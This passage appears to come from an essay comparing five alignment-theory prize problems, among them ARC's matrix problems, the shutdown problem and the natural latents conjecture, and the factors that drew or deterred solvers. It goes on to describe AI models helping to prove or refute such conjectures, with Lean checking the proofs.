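| Problem | How exact? | What solvers had to learn | Visible partial progress | Reward | Did the posers still want the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix completion | Exact | Little beyond algorithms | Weaker dependence on precision | $5,000 | Much less by the end |
| Trust in successors | Exact theorems, informal goal | Logic and MIRI's reasons for using it | Hard for outsiders to see | No prize | Yes |
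| Learning-theoretic agenda | Open-ended topics | A large new theory | Depended on judges | $50,000 and perhaps a job | Yes |
| Shutdown problem | Exact theorems, informal goal | Standard decision theory | New theorems and proposals | Publication | Yes |
| Natural latents | Exact except for the allowed error | Information theory | Special cases, smaller errors | $500 | Yes |

Difficulty explains why nobody solved ARC's matrix problems as posed, but it doesn't explain why people stay away from a problem. ARC came to suspect that the first matrix problem couldn't be solved with logarithmic dependence on precision, and it discouraged newcomers before the contest had closed. The natural latents conjecture went unsolved for more than a year, yet Harwood and Gillen kept working on it after the bounty had closed. ALTER's prize drew almost nobody, although entrants could choose the easiest question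 they could find within eight topics.

The ELK contest showed that vagueness doesn't keep people away either. Vagueness mainly prevents solvers from telling whether they have succeeded. This was a serious problem for MIRI's agenda and would have been one for ALTER's entrants, but not for Angell, who knew exactly which part of ARC's requirement he had missed.

How much people had to learn before starting fits the cases better. Angell needed no knowledge of alignment and already had the right tool. Thornley's readers already knew what completeness was. Anyone who wanted ALTER's prize had to learn infra-Bayesianism. Even MIRI's expert reviewers didn't see the point of some papers. De Bona's work on the no-coincidence conjecture also fits, because the conjecture uses ordinary complexity theory and he could try to strengthen it without a prize or an invitation.

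Professional credit probably matters too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of how much a solver must learn first, because a problem in the language of an established discipline is both easier to start and easier to publish. The grain of truth problem and the matrix problems had both advantages, while the learning-theoretic agenda had neither. A lack of credit can't be why nobody solved the matrix problems, since ARC compared a solution to a STOC paper.

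ARC also changed its mind too late for that to explain why the problem had gone unsolved. The change mattered more to the next researcher, because an algorithm that improved on Angell's would have answered the published question without giving ARC the estimator it now wanted. Someone who had read only the original announcement would not have known this.

We can't tell from five cases how much each factor matters, because the cases differ in several ways at once and alignment problems that nobody noticed left no record for comparison. The cases do count against the views that exactness is enough to produce a solution and that money is enough to attract entrants. The shutdown problem comes closest to an experiment, since MIRI and Thornley posed much the same question to different readers. But nine years passed between the two papers, and AI became far more prominent in that time.

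It's also unclear whether Harwood, Gillen and the people in the ELK contest count as outsiders. Harwood and Gillen didn't belong to the group that posed their problem, but they already worked on the theory of agents. Attracting people from a neighbouring group is easier than attracting a complexity theorist who has never thought about alignment, which happened in only a few of these cases.

### When the solver is an AI system

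In 2026 an exact hypothesis in cryptography was quickly disproved. It concerned polynomials that equal zero whenever certain simple constraints hold. Each can be written as a sum of the constraints, each multiplied by another polynomial. Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues had suggested that the coefficients in some such sum never have to be more than polynomially larger, in total, than those of the original polynomial. *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (Jin, 2026) proves that they sometimes have to be exponentially larger. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the core idea of the proof, and Zhengzhong Jin checked and reorganised it.

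This was a recent hypothesis, but AI systems have also solved old problems. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Nobody had made progress on the main questions in these problems for at least a decade, and each solution cost less than $2,000 in computation at list prices. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them, so the success rate is unknown.

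AI models have also helped with a few alignment problems. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample that led ARC to give up on its formal test for mechanistic estimators, and language models helped Lorell prove the natural latents conjecture. Other people soon used models to reduce the factor in his result from 1,771 to 698 and later to 96, with Lean checking the proofs. Another proof showed that the true factor is at least 1.948, slightly above what earlier searches had found.

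Claude Opus 5 also refuted a stronger version of the conjecture, with a counterexample short enough to follow by hand. In that version, the deterministic latent must make X and Y at least as independent as the stochastic latent does, and only the other errors may grow by a constant factor.

1. Let X be a fair coin and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong with probability q. Write h for the uncertainty about X that remains when Y is known.
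2. Let the stochastic latent reveal X with probability λ and otherwise show a blank. Its redundancy errors, the second and third in the list for coin flips, add up to λh.
3. A deterministic latent can't use chance in this way. If it is constant, X and Y stay more dependent than the rule allows. If it is not constant, the uncertainties about it given X and given Y add up to at least h.

The deterministic latent is therefore worse by a factor of at least 1/λ, which is 100 when λ is 0.01 and grows without bound as λ approaches 0. This does not refute the original conjecture, because that conjecture counts all the errors together. A constant latent is therefore allowed, and its error is not much larger than the stochastic latent's.

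Several obstacles that kept human solvers away matter less when a model does the work. A model doesn't need a publication, and it can start on an unfamiliar theory without months of study. Some people worked on natural latents mainly to use up computation they had already paid for. One of them spent a great many tokens on the problem even though they didn't think it was especially important to the larger research programme.

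Another researcher spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable to prove the conjecture and a further week asking it to write the proof in Lean. Fable found and repaired flaws dozens of times, and the researcher gave up because it was unclear how much of the argument was valid.

Even a checked proof can establish the wrong statement. One participant used GPT-5.6 to extend Lorell's theorem to any number of variables, then noticed that the result covered a weaker kind of latent than intended. Later work covered the intended kind. This error was less likely with Lorell's own theorem, because someone else had written the conjecture in Lean before he published and could confirm that his proof also settled that version.

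Lorell chose not to write out the 1,771 proof in prose, and he is still looking for a proof that people can understand. He and Wentworth had valued their flawed 2025 proof partly for what they thought they had learned from it about latents. Researchers can rely on the new theorem, but so far they have learned less from it about which definition to try next.

For the two agendas that attracted the fewest outsiders, AI systems help only after someone has written an exact question. Lean can't check whether a definition is unexpected or whether a theorem about proofs addresses the underlying problem of trust. ALTER's judges would have had to read every theorem a model sent them and decide which were substantial.
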